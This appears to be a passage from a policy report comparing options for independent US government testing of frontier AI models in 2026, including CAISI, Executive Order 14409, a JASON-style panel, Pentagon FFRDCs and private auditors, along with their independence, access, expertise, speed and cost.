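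The laboratory's independence from Commerce is less certain. If it found that a leading American model leaks private data more readily than a Chinese one, the finding would embarrass a department that is trying to sell American AI abroad and would normally control the finding's release. The Federation wants researchers to be free to publish, and cites experts who think a sponsor should set "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. That protects the laboratory's choice of methods better than its ability to release embarrassing results. A clause in the agreement that lets the laboratory publish after a fixed period for security review would protect that ability more firmly.

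The design's main strength is expertise, because the operator could attract specialists by paying more than the civil service and offering research work that companies don't. Access would depend on developers' consent, as it does for everyone else. The laboratory would be slow to set up, but once open it could test new models under a standing order.

### An office inside the government

CAISI already exists, and its history in 2026 shows what an in-house office can do and what can happen to it. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had testing agreements with five leading developers, despite its small budget. Its staff also published assessments of open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, although NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the office said little about its methods.

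#### Three directors in a few months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the office. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in *The Hill* that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A department official gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided "to move in a different direction" while he was still being brought on board.

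Having a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic's models raises a fair question about conflicts of interest, one a rival developer might have asked. But the usual remedies, such as selling shares or staying out of decisions about a former employer, would not have answered an objection to where Burns had worked. If the White House disqualifies people for having worked at an unpopular company, the office loses many of the people who know most about frontier models.

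Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then also became CAISI's acting director.

#### The order to stop publishing

In June, White House officials told the office to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal account in the Hindustan Times. The officials, who included national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI defended the office in talks with the administration.

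Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But this is a better reason to withhold particular findings than to withhold all of them. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the office was still not publishing them.

The Associated Press then reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. They may be right about the money, but officials who depend on the White House for attention and money have less reason to bring it unwelcome results.

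#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. It tells security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that scores highly enough becomes a "covered frontier model." The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids.

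According to the think tank IAPS, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered after consulting other officials. NIST only advises on the threshold. The order therefore moved the most sensitive testing away from the civilian office that had been doing it.

Developers may refuse to take part, and the order does not create a license. But refusing could be risky, so developers may not see the government's request as optional. NDTV reports that in June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds.

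The order left the agencies to define a covered model and provided no new money. The White House finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the national cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

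The government could publish the threshold that triggers an AI review and keep the hacking tests classified. Developers would then know whether to expect a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* compares this with export controls on hardware, where officials publish measures such as processor speed so that companies know when the rules apply.

#### A larger version

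Another Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes enlarging the office under the name CAISI+. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

The plan includes a computing facility cut off from outside networks and built to the strictest of RAND's five security levels. Staff could store a copy of a model's weights there and use nuclear secrets in tests. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. Until the facility was ready, the office would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories.

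By law, the director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. No FFRDC has this access, so a warning from CAISI+ would probably reach the president sooner. But the director's legal role would not stop a White House from removing a director it disliked. The memo also proposes a five-year authorization from Congress, a GAO review after three years, and a National Academies study of the office's scientific rigor. These would at least let people outside the administration examine the work regularly.

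Under the memo's schedule, CAISI+ would take more than 18 months to reach full strength, no faster than creating an FFRDC. Its advantage is that the existing staff could keep testing in the meantime.

An FFRDC would have been better protected than CAISI in some of the events of 2026. Its director would work for the operator, so the White House could not have dismissed the director directly, although officials could have pressed the operator to do so. But a sponsor that controls publication could have stopped the reports just as easily.

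### A JASON for AI

A panel modeled on JASON would be the cheapest of the four designs, at roughly $7 million to $9 million a year if it cost as much as JASON does. Its members would work only part-time, so they could not test every new model.

Panel members could, however, check whether other people's tests are sound. For example, the NSA could ask the panel whether its classified hacking tests measure what an attacker could do. The members could read the tests, look at past results, and consider whether a model might fail because it ran out of tokens rather than because it lacked the skill. JASON did similar work in 1995, when it assessed the case for small nuclear tests using data the government already held. The NSA's framework has no outside check of this kind.

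Company ties would be a bigger problem for an AI panel than they were for JASON's founders. Many leading AI researchers work at AI companies, and many professors consult for these companies, own shares in them or have started their own. JASON's traditional requirement of a tenured university post would exclude company employees but not professors who own shares.

The panel could bar anyone with a financial tie, but it would lose some of the best-informed people. It could ask members to sell their holdings, as the chair of Britain's AI Security Institute did, although employees of private companies cannot always do so. The most practical rule would let people with ties brief the panel and answer its questions, but leave the discussion and writing to members without ties. A public list of members and their interests, which JASON does not publish, would help outsiders check for conflicts that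 members might overlook in their friends. The panel's host organization could do the screening, as RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses do for their staff.

Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his existing science panel, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the Associated Press. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, joined the council in 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. He may be right about some tests, and an advisory committee is allowed to include people with strong views and commercial interests. But the president chooses the council's members, so they lack the protection JASON gained by refusing DARPA's three candidates.

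An AI panel could give frank advice as long as an agency kept funding it. It would have access to classified government information, but to little company information beyond what the companies volunteered. It could help improve the next year's tests, but it could not give advice quickly enough for a 30-day review.

### New work for the existing centers

Liu's plan would give the work to four centers that the Pentagon already sponsors: MITRE's largest center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and one run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Using existing centers would avoid the Pentagon ban and the 17-month wait.

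Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both helps write the tests and decides which models meet the threshold, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. A mistake could delay a harmless model at great cost to its developer or let a dangerous one through. Liu proposes having an FFRDC do the testing instead.

The proposal's full text, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), describes the process. The security agencies would write the classified tests. When a developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department would issue a task order to one of the centers, and the developer would give that center direct access. The center would run the tests in an isolated network, keep full logs, and send a classified report listing, for each threshold, whether the model exceeds it, does not exceed it, or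 is "undetermined". The NSA director would make the final decision.

Liu takes the idea from FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud computing, in which outside assessors write the report and an agency official accepts or rejects the risk. The middle verdict between "yes" and "no" is a good feature, because testers limited to those two answers will sometimes guess.

Liu roughly estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million and later years $20 million to $50 million, initially for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Liu says a firm estimate would have to come from the department and the centers. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years, under 1% of the 6,053 that Congress currently allows, but it would displace other work because the Pentagon already wants more from its centers than the ceiling permits.

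The 30-day limit makes staffing tighter than the yearly totals suggest. Liu assigns 20 to 30 staff-years to the testing itself, which is at least one staff-year per evaluation. A center needs about 12 full-time people to finish a staff-year of work in a month. A team of 20 to 30 could therefore test only one or two models at once, and developers sometimes release models within days of each other.

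Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because developers cannot fund them. Most of their income does come from other sources. But under the regulation, each sponsoring agreement determines whether a center may work for companies, and the Software Engineering Institute has already worked with OpenAI to write advice on testing. The department could address this by forbidding each center from doing paid work for developers whose models it tests.

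Independence from the sponsor is harder to secure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers. Liu's plan separates the testers from the person who makes the decision, but both still answer to the defense secretary, and the center's report would be classified. The NSA director would have to overrule a center in writing, which is better than having no center review at all. If the plan also required the center to send its report to the congressional intelligence committees, people with no part in the decision could see when the director had overruled it.

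The other doubt is whether the centers have enough expertise, since few of their staff have worked with unreleased frontier models. The one-year pilot that Liu suggests as a fallback would be a good way to find out how fast they could learn.

### Private auditors

The administration has so far put more effort into a different approach, securing commitments from companies. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside firm's audit and a review by the board of directors, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies also agreed to try to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways.

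Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that Trump set up after the accord, suggested in October that the auditors could report to corporate boards while the government kept the ability to check and enforce compliance. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government would still need people with the technical skill to check compliance, and the question of who would employ them remains.

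A draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would provide for independent audits, security testing and more disclosure by frontier developers, according to Tech Policy Press. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would depend on the industry as a whole, though not on any single developer.

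Auditors can be small and quick, pay market salaries and, with a company's cooperation, see more than CAISI does, as OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators showed. They also don't need an act of Congress and aren't subject to a staff-year ceiling. Their weakness is a conflict of interest, since a company can switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. A law could reduce the problem by having an agency assign auditors to companies and having the companies pay into a common fund.

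The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a market of private assessors is worth building. It examines a framework that would require a CAISSI evaluation before release but rely on private assessors for other work. The institute thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. Private assessors make more sense when there are thousands of companies to inspect, as in financial auditing.

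The institute also found a weakness that would affect any government tester. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. An understaffed tester would therefore let models through by being late. This makes the budget as important as the legal power to test and favors whichever design Congress is willing to fund.

### The designs compared

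The ratings in the table are judgments, and the costs of the proposed bodies are their advocates' estimates. The existing centers could probably start formal testing soonest, and a small panel could check their tests at little extra cost. Of the government designs, only CAISI already has agreements with the developers, so closing it or letting it decline would set back all the others. None of the proposals for a government adviser would by itself require a developer to hand over a model.

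| | New FFRDC at Commerce | In-house office | JASON-style panel | Existing Pentagon centers | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from sellers | Strong, if the operator has no ties | Strong, though hiring from companies raises questions | Depends on the rule for members with company ties | Strong, if the centers take no paid work from developers | Weak while companies choose and pay |
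| Independence from the sponsor | Moderate; Commerce also promotes AI exports | Weak; the White House can remove directors and stop reports | Strong while the contract lasts | Moderate at best; the NSA and the centers share a department | Strong toward the government, weak toward the company |
| Access | By consent of developers | Agreements with five developers | Government secrets, little from companies | By consent, for up to 30 days | Potentially the deepest, on the company's terms |
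| Expertise | Potentially strong; flexible pay | Small staff; federal pay limits | Eminent but part-time | Strong in cybersecurity, less tested on frontier models | Strong in a few small groups |
| Speed | About 17 months to a contract, then hiring | Working now; over 18 months to full strength | Months for each study | Can start with a task order | Some already at work |
| Yearly cost | A few tens of millions for the pilot; about $130 million in full | $10 million now; $67 million to $155 million if enlarged | About $7 million to $9 million, going by JASON | $20 million to $50 million after the first year | Companies pay |
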